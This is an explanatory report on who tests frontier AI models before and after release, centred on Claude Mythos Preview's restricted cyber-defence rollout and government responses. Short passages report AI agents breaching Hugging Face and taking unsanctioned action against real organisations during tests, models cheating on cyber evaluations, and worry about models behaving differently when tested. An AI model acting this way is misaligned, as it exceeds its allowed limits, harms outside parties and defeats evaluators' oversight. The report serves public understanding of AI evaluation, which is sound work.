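# Who can test frontier AI before release, and who has to react afterwards

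## How frontier models are tested before and after release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train such models, and each decides who outside the company may use or test a new model before the public can. Governments have an interest in that decision because a model that is good at repairing software tends to be good at breaking into it too, and one that can troubleshoot laboratory work might help somebody make a weapon. The American and British governments have tested some new models before release, but most other governments learn what a model can do only after it is on sale.

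A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, regardless of its intended use. In a "capture the flag" task, for example, an evaluator sets up a computer with a security weakness, hides a short text (the "flag") on it, and gives the model software tools and instructions to find the flag. Returning the right text shows that the model got in. Because a program can check the answer, the evaluator can run the exercise hundreds of times on many targets and report a success rate. Britain's AI Security Institute made extensive use of these tasks in its first year, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). It also used question sets, sessions in which experts probed the model, and studies that compared people who had a model's help with people who had only ordinary tools such as internet search.

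A success rate is hard to interpret without a comparison to human skill. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute reported that models had started to complete cyber tasks that typically require ten or more years of experience. In 2023, they had managed only apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year.

A test score is more useful before release than after. Before release, the developer can still strengthen the model's safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests), restrict who gets it, or hold it back. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with published policies built around capability thresholds, such as the ability to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A government that sees the score early can start fixing its own software while few people have access to the model. If the score arrives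 after release, people are already exposed to the risk it describes. At either point, a reassuring score is only limited evidence of safety, and in 2024 AISI thought the science was too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

### Who does the testing

The developer always tests first, since nobody else has the model. Everyone after that needs the developer's permission or has to wait.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body founded in November 2023 and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests frontier models for risks such as helping with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot oblige a company to hand over a model and depends on the companies' goodwill.

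Its American counterpart is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes the federal government's later switch from the term "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". NIST has retitled the centre's official page to match, as *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but the page still also uses the better-known abbreviation CAISI. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, and assesses the models of foreign rivals.

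The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign the Code of Practice that accompanies the Act agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access.

Private evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular test models under contracts with developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that the public seldom sees the terms and that the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said of evaluators' relationship with developers that "you have to stay on their good side" (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

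Some governments with no frontier developer and no testing agreement still have testing institutes. An international network with ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, completed its first guidance on evaluation methods in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This guidance helps institutes run better tests, but they still need access to models.

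### From internal use to open weights

Companies usually use a new model internally before releasing it. Staff write code and run experiments with it, the company's own teams evaluate it, and outsiders can test it only by invitation. This stage now looks less safe than it once did. In July 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI's models autonomously breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, concluded that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", and some evaluators now want outside testing to begin during training. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) similarly describes risks as emerging earlier, during development itself. If so, testing that starts a week before launch comes too late for some of those risks.

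Some models then go through a restricted release, in which the developer chooses which organisations get access. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The chosen partners can try the model on their own systems, and a government institute may test it if the developer agrees. A government without access is in roughly the same position as any member of the public.

After general release, anyone with an account can test the model, including every government that the developer left out of pre-release testing. But they test the product as sold, with its filters and a cap on each customer's usage. The filters can hide what the model can do without them, and the cap can leave testers with too few runs for a reliable result.

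The last stage begins when a developer, often a different one, publishes an open-weight model of about the same ability. Anyone, including an attacker, can then download, run and alter the model without permission, and nobody can recall it. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, AISI found in July 2026 that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed on cyber tasks much like closed models from four to seven months earlier; through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. This lag sets a rough limit on how much warning an early test can give. Even the best-equipped governments test at this stage. CAISI, for example, assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai had released it in June 2026.

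### Access to the model, information and time

"Early access" can mean anything from a few days of typing questions into a chat window to a month with access to the model's inner workings. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into access to the model, information about the model, and time.

One scale of access to the model itself starts at no access before release. With black-box access, the evaluator sends requests and reads the outputs, sometimes together with the model's written reasoning. Good black-box access also includes a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse requests, and a way to turn the filters off. Grey-box access adds limited access to the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word fragment, or permission to train it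 further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets the evaluator see everything the model computes while producing an answer, as well as the signals that steer its training.

The information falls into four groups: training data, the configuration in which the model will run, the developer's own test results, and the safety measures. A developer can disclose each minimally, substantially or comprehensively. For internal test results, minimal disclosure is little more than an assurance. For example, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Comprehensive disclosure would mean full reports and transcripts.

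The time testers get with a model ranges from none to more than 20 business days. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels and match these to the standards named in the EU's Code. The matching is their own interpretation, and they say the Code allows others.

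| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, with a helpful-only version and filters that the tester can turn off | AL1 plus grey-box tools, such as further training on the tester's data | AL2 plus white-box access |
| Information | System prompt, available tools, topics in the training data, assurances about internal tests, details of safety measures | AL1 plus run-time settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | AL2 plus full internal reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data |
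| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that hinge on the result |

A week with a model is well short of the time required for even AL1, the lowest access level, however good the rest of the access is. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Anyone can use these methods on an open-weight model, so a government may get its deepest access only after release, when it can do least with the results.

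Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Someone who sees enough of a model's internals may be able to reconstruct details of its design, and a leaked list of weak points in the filters would help attackers. Supervising visitors takes staff time, and a long test may delay a launch. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems with remote access through controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and accounts that expire, and they consider AL2 clearly feasible for the companies. I see no obvious flaw in these measures as an answer to the security concerns, but delay is harder to resolve because the more time evaluators get, the later the launch may be.

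### How a test misses a dangerous capability

A false negative is a test that misses a capability the model has. In the hidden-flag test, an evaluator might have only the version of the model meant for sale, which refuses to attack the target computer. The evaluator records a failure, but the model may be capable of the attack and carry it out later if a clever user persuades it. Testing a helpful-only version would show whether the model has the capability, which is why AISI calls access to one essential.

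Problems caused by missing information are harder to notice. If a model fails a test, the evaluator cannot easily tell whether the model is weak or the test is badly built. If the evaluator knew that the developer's staff had got the same model to succeed, they would have reason to suspect the test and could fix it.

Evaluators have to limit how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a model can use in each attempt, and the limit affects the results. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose those were the chances of capturing one particular flag, and an evaluator made ten independent attempts. All ten would fail about 60% of the time with the smaller budget (0.95 to the tenth power), but only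 about 3% of the time with the larger one. An evaluator using the smaller budget would therefore record no successes more often than not, even though the model can capture the flag.

Measurements by the AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that this happens in practice. In its March study, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *More compute, more capability*, which AISI published in mid-2026, reports that no model completed it on fewer than 30 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task that frontier models could finish with 80% reliability from about 2 hours of human working time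 to about 14.

The time limit makes the usage cap more restrictive. A modest suite of 100 tasks with ten attempts each comes to 50 billion tokens if every run uses its full 50 million. Finishing in five days would take about 116,000 tokens a second, nonstop. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection with other testers and quickly hit its cap. Money is less of an obstacle at this size. At the average of around $10 a run that AISI reported in March, the suite would cost about $10,000. The cost rises quickly with larger token budgets and harder tasks, because each doubling of the tokens raises the score by only about the same number of percentage points.

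It is uncertain how far this applies beyond computer security. More tokens help most where a model can check its own work, as it can with code. AISI found that every model's performance on a set of healthcare questions levelled off within the usual token budget. Tests can also overstate a model's ability. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that completes a task by cheating may look more skilled than it is. Chan worries about models that recognise a test and behave differently in it. More time lets evaluators investigate both problems, but it does not solve the second.

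### What a tester needs besides the model

Testing infrastructure means the staff, computing power, test environments, secure premises and agreements with developers that an evaluation needs. A government can have the legal authority to test models and still lack most of these.

Skilled staff are probably the scarcest resource for testing. A serious evaluation needs people who can get the most out of a model, people who can break its safeguards, and specialists in biology or hacking who can judge the answers. The American think tank CNAS (2025) found that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the US government was trying to catch up. Test material can be expensive too. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder cyber benchmark would require buying knowledge of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

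Staff also need weeks to test a model. AISI's 2024 scheme had three tiers. Automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. The standard tier took one to two weeks and included some manual work. Full expert probing, used after a worrying result, took several weeks. With less than a week of access, staff can run the automated tests but do little else. AISI tries to save time by designing its tests and drafting the report before the model arrives.

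Test environments have to stop the model from acting outside them. The *Incident Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI) discloses that in July 2026 AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with internet access and with some safety filters turned off, and that in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most of its work around the start of October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, which it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A new testing organisation would need comparable protection from the first day. Testers also need to keep other people out, which is the purpose of secure premises. AISI, for example, divides its staff into groups with separate access and gives each company and each pre-release test a code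 name.

Some of this is free to copy, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) published much of its method and software in June 2026 in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. The playbook covers writing and isolating evaluations, connecting to developers' models, giving researchers a platform to work on, and running the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. A government that adopts it still has to find staff and a supercomputer.

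Evaluators have to negotiate access to unreleased models with developers. Their agreements settle which version of the model the evaluator gets, for how long, and whether the developer may log the test questions, which it could then use to prepare its next model. A third party can disrupt these agreements. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House wanted the US to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them. By 11 October it had withdrawn its request that the companies keep unreleased models from AISI, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

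### System cards

Those without access read the system card, the developer's document describing a new model and its test results, often including what outside evaluators found. For many governments it is the first detailed evidence about a model, and sometimes the only evidence for weeks. The public even learned from Anthropic's system card that AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

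Even an honest card may not give readers enough information to judge it. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some developers report only how the model performs with its safeguards on, which makes it look less dangerous than it will be once somebody bypasses them. A score of zero on a cyber test also means little if the card omits the token budget. By March 2026, some organisations had begun to report such limits, but AISI did not yet find the practice consistent.

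Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and place the best current practice at the first. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. A government that relies on the card has less information than an auditor at the first level. It can check the developer's figures once the model is on sale, but under the same filters and usage caps as every other customer.

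## Claude Mythos Preview: who could test it first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not offer the model to the general public. It still published a system card, its first for a model without a general release. Only organisations that Anthropic gave access to the model could check the card's figures.

Anthropic's staff had used an early version since 24 February, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In their tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and wrote exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) for many of them. It did nearly all of this without human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the example of a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic thought the same skills would help attackers if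 anybody could buy the model. The company's own safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to hold the model back, but it chose to do so and decided who would get access.

### The access list

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, was the main way to get early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The announcement names Anthropic and eleven other members: the large technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network equipment makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered the whole group up to $100 million of free usage. Many partners had been using the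 model for several weeks before the announcement.

Members could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their use but did not block requests its filters flagged, because defenders have to ask many of the same questions as attackers. Members could therefore see more of what the model could do than ordinary customers usually can.

Governments had a separate, less visible route to the model. The system card mentions that "government organizations" tested it before the announcement but doesn't name any. Access was uneven even within the American government. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that in mid-April the White House was still negotiating terms for federal agencies, while Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that CISA, the agency that helps American banks and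 power plants defend their networks, had no access on 21 April, although some other agencies were already using the model.

On 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, adding to the original 50 or so. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose them mainly for the number of people who depend on them. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The group included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and each had to meet security requirements before getting the model. The countries included France, Germany, India, Japan and Australia, according to a *Financial Times* source cited in TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Separately, Anthropic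 offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which was still negotiating the conditions when heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* appeared. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing members into a broader scheme with three levels of access, which also covers its later model Mythos 5.1.

### What AISI found

The AI Security Institute had the model before the 7 April announcement and published its results on 13 April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* was the most detailed public account from any government.

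AISI began with capture-the-flag tasks. Until April 2025, no model could complete the ones AISI rates expert level. Mythos Preview succeeded on these 73% of the time, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

Each of those tasks tests a single skill. On AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones", a full attack takes 32 steps across a simulated corporate network, from first exploring it to controlling all of it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Most of that lead came from the three completed attempts, since the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps.

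The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an organisation that runs industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

AISI cautioned that its ranges had no human defenders, lacked security software that real networks often have, and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The testers had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access, and that nobody yet knew how it would perform against well-defended ones. However, its scores were still rising at the 100-million-token limit, so the model would probably have done better with a larger token budget.

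The AI Security Institute (AISI) then received a newer version of the model and reported its results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version completed the "The Last Ones" range in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts.

In ten attempts each, two versions that both had a 45% chance of completing the range would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The improvement on "The Last Ones" could be luck, although the "Cooling Tower" result also suggests an improvement. AISI's shorter tasks could no longer distinguish between strong models. Mythos Preview solved the six longest, which take human experts eight hours or more, on every attempt, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

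Glasswing members received the newer and much stronger version on 7 April, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the American research group Epoch AI. AISI's April figures therefore described a weaker model than the one about 50 organisations were already using. People relying on those figures could not have known this until AISI published again.

### Eight European agencies

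In the week after the announcement, Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in continental Europe about their access. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* summarises the answers. Only Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. Its president, Claudia Plattner, said the talks had given the agency insight into how the model worked, but the BSI had not been able to test it. ENISA would not comment, and the European Commission did not answer when Politico asked whether its AI Office had access.

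Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic’s Spooky AI Party* reports that some agencies had apparently had a limited preview of an unknown kind, so the survey does not prove that nobody in Europe had seen anything. But neither Gizmodo nor Politico mentions an agency that had run a full test, and a Dutch spokesperson told Politico that the real impact of the flaws was "difficult to verify without technical details".

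British officials moved faster. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government had acted on AISI's findings but did not say how. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic's Mythos*, the government sent business leaders an open letter two days after AISI published its findings. The government could cite its own measurements when it warned them that the model was better at attacking computer systems than any other model AISI had tested.

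AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control who can log in, configure systems safely and keep good logs. A Dutch or German agency could have given the same advice without seeing the model, and it could read AISI's results for free. But it could not run the model on its own country's systems or choose what to test, and it had to trust another government's judgement of what to publish.

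### Banks and their supervisors

Financial authorities reacted within days, mostly without having used the model. On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large banks to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a legal commentary, puts the number of banks at five. Every other bank had to learn about the meeting from the press or from someone who attended.

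Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026) reported that Canada's finance ministry and central bank discussed the model with bank executives that same week. FStech's *ECB to meet with bankers about potential Anthropic risks* reported that officials from the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority met the National Cyber Security Centre in London, and that supervisors at the European Central Bank (ECB) started gathering information to question banks. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, asked Anthropic to brief the Board on what the model was finding.

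By May, some large American banks had the model and were hurrying to fix scores of weaknesses it had flagged, according to *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today. The British government had used its early access to measure the danger, but British banks did not have the model. On 29 May, more than six weeks after AISI published its results, Bailey said the banks still could not use it to check their own systems for flaws, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*.

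Euro area banks had no access to Claude Mythos Preview. Finance ministers demanded access for them, but the European Commission's talks with Anthropic had made little progress by mid-May, according to The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws*. The ECB asked American banks with access to tell their European peers what they had learned, and Anthropic began to let members of its Glasswing programme share findings with outsiders. BNP Paribas, a French bank, was working with the French developer Mistral on a European alternative.

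Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, told banks that lack of access to Mythos was "not an excuse for inaction". In the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026), an interview from 13 May, he said they could search for flaws with the AI tools they already had. They should also fix minor flaws immediately rather than in a later update, since Mythos could combine several into a serious attack. Installing published fixes had become more urgent too, because a model can quickly identify a flaw from its fix and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Elderson added that banks without access might learn from what the banks with access did first.

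In July the ECB turned this advice into a deadline. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) told the heads of the largest euro area banks to submit action plans by 31 October. The plans had to cover faster repairs, better monitoring and the security of outside suppliers. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on computer risks from September to February. Canepa reported for Reuters that other central banks were less prescriptive. Bailey said the Bank of England would not be "issuing edicts", and the Federal Reserve's head of supervision favoured a lighter touch for lower-risk uses of AI. On the day of Buch's letter, euro area banks still had no access to Mythos, although Anthropic had extended Glasswing to organisations in several euro area countries five weeks earlier.

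Very little in these plans required testing Mythos Preview, and most of it would be sensible whatever the model could do. But treating every flaw as urgent creates risks of its own, as *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) explains. It is a warning from the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system. Banks normally test a fix before installing it, because a bad one can take a payment system offline. If too many critical fixes arrive at once, a bank has to choose between staying exposed and skipping some of the tests. Banks with access to the model could have used it to decide which flaws in their own software to fix first, while the rest had to guess.

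### Was the danger exaggerated?

Some critics called the restrictions overblown or dismissed them as publicity, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Some evidence supported them. GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and its launch had not led to a catastrophe. The security company AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, one of the most heavily checked code libraries in the world, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

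Other users were much more impressed. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, roughly ten times the number it had found with Opus 4.6. By June, Glasswing members had found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. XBOW, a security company with access, found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. But the advantage shrank when XBOW accounted for cost, and giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

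Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. Epoch had tested Mythos Preview before the announcement, according to the system card, but its review draws on published results and some correspondence with the people who ran the benchmarks. Epoch distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit for a flaw that someone has already found, two skills that much of the argument had treated as one.

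On exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI thought the difference was real and gave two explanations for why others had missed it. Some comparisons had used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others relied on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum, so even a large difference in ability would barely affect the scores.

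The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Some of this increase may have come from extra searching rather than a better model, because Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million in free usage, and people who spend far more on searching will find more flaws with almost any good tool. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws were serious.

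This reading seems fair. On this reading, the critics are partly right about finding flaws, but Anthropic's central claim about exploiting them still holds. An attacker has to do both, so if flaws were already fairly easy to find, a large improvement in exploiting them is enough to make attacks more likely. Epoch AI thought that wide availability would force defenders to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

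### Why outsiders could not settle it

The obvious way to compare Mythos Preview with an older model is to give both the same code and budget and count the flaws each finds. An agency without access to Mythos Preview could run only the older model. AISLE did roughly this half of the comparison, but its results don't settle whether an older model could find the same flaws unaided, because recognising a flaw that Anthropic has already described may be much easier than finding it.

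Outsiders could not inspect most of the flaws either. Anthropic gave details of only some flaws, all of which the software's makers had already repaired. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. Once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had written that description by April. Until then, outsiders cannot use the hash to judge whether the flaw is serious. Anthropic had a good reason for this secrecy, because publishing unrepaired flaws would help attackers, but it meant that a European agency in April had to take the claim of "thousands" of flaws largely on trust.

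The system card's section on outside cyber tests describes results very similar to AISI's, including a completed attack on a corporate network and a failure on an industrial one, but it does not name the tester. It says the tester had an early snapshot of the model, but readers could not tell how much the version given to partners had improved on that snapshot.

Even with access, AISI could not say how the model would perform against a well-defended network, because AISI's test ranges had no defenders. A second government with access could have worked on that question at the same time, or repeated AISI's tests with more attempts.

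### Anthropic's reasons, and the objections

Anthropic gave two main reasons for restricting the model. The first was that it did not yet have safeguards good enough for general release. Filters would have to stop attackers without blocking the many defenders who ask similar questions, and in June Anthropic said it had not built such filters and knew of no other developer that had. The second was that it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, and wanted defenders to repair as much as possible before then.

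*The Oracle's Gambit* offers some theoretical support for the second reason. It models the release as a game in which the developer moves first and the other players respond. With the paper's estimates for Mythos Preview, the best choice was to give defenders exclusive access for about 168 days, which lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. When the paper varied its assumptions, some period of early access was still the best choice in at least 80% of cases. The exact length depends on the calibration and is less certain than this general conclusion. But if 168 days is roughly right, more than half of the period had passed by 7 July, when euro zone banks were still waiting.

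The choice of members is also more defensible than it may look from Europe. Companies worldwide run software from Microsoft, Apple, Cisco and the Linux community, so a repair made in California protects a bank in Frankfurt once the bank installs the update. A small group is easier to vet and monitor. These arguments do not cover software that a European bank wrote for itself, or systems that are common in one country and rare in the United States.

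The more basic objection is that a company made the decision. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told Politico he found it deeply concerning that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who advised on the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers, objected to private control over models with such far-reaching effects and called for agreed rules on disclosure and oversight. The European Systemic Risk Board worried that if only some countries or kinds of institution get access, banks elsewhere will be at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to how well they are run, and the EU's single financial market may fragment.

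Anthropic's announcement does little to ease the fear that politics influenced the list, because in it Anthropic cites the model's abilities as a reason to keep America and its allies well ahead of everyone else in AI. But Anthropic also suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might be better suited to run this work in the long term, which concedes part of the objection.

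*Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, from CEPA, a think tank that works on US-European relations, puts more of the responsibility on Europe. It argues that keeping the model out may have been rational under Europe's own rules. Europe had no secure facility for testing such a model, and the EU's AI Act had no restricted route that would let officials evaluate it without triggering wide disclosure duties. That may explain why Anthropic was cautious about giving the model to EU institutions. It explains less well why banks had to wait, because a bank doesn't need a government testing facility to scan its own code, and British banks, which are outside the EU's rules, were waiting too.

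A European government that wanted access depended on Washington as well as Anthropic. In June the US government used export controls to restrict the company's most advanced models. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* concludes from this that European defenders need alternatives, since Washington can cut off access on its own.

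## The US government's review before release

The US government made its first formal agreements to test new models in August 2024, nearly two years before it forced one off the market. The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies would give it major new models before and after public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* from NIST, the standards agency to which the institute belongs. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies "in close collaboration" with its British counterpart.

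CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified facilities. The 2026 announcement does not mention Britain or any plan to publish results, and it does not give CAISI the power to delay a release.

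### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. He had pulled an earlier draft in May, hours before its signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China, according to an article in Just Security, a website on law and national security. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners got it, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. The signed order allows up to 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

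The order applies to "covered frontier models", a term it does not publicly define. The full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring a model's cyber abilities. The director of the NSA, America's electronic intelligence agency, decides what score makes a model "covered" after consulting officials from the White House, CISA and the Pentagon. Because only cyber abilities count, a model that was dangerous because of its knowledge of biology would fall outside the order, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

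A developer first asks the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together to protect critical infrastructure. General release comes later, and the order sets no length for the partner stage.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the government's lead over the public can be longer than the "30 days before release" that people often cite. The lead can also be much shorter, since 30 days is a maximum and a developer could offer three. The full 30 days would give testers at least 20 working days, just enough to meet the time requirement in Charnock and colleagues' lowest access level.

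The order does not specify which agency tests a particular model. It does not mention CAISI, even though NIST describes CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in government. The director of NIST is only one of the officials the three lead agencies must consult. As written, the order has an intelligence agency set the threshold and gives CAISI, a civilian office that has completed more than 40 evaluations, at most an advisory role.

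The order also deals with defence. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse, later called GOLD EAGLE, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. CISA had to make it easier for organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, while the agencies were still working on the framework. The two models have the same underlying capabilities. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was meant for the general public, while Mythos 5 was for selected users.

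In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, US officials, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). They did not find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous requests. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable for any developer.

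At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its users by nationality. Its other models stayed available.

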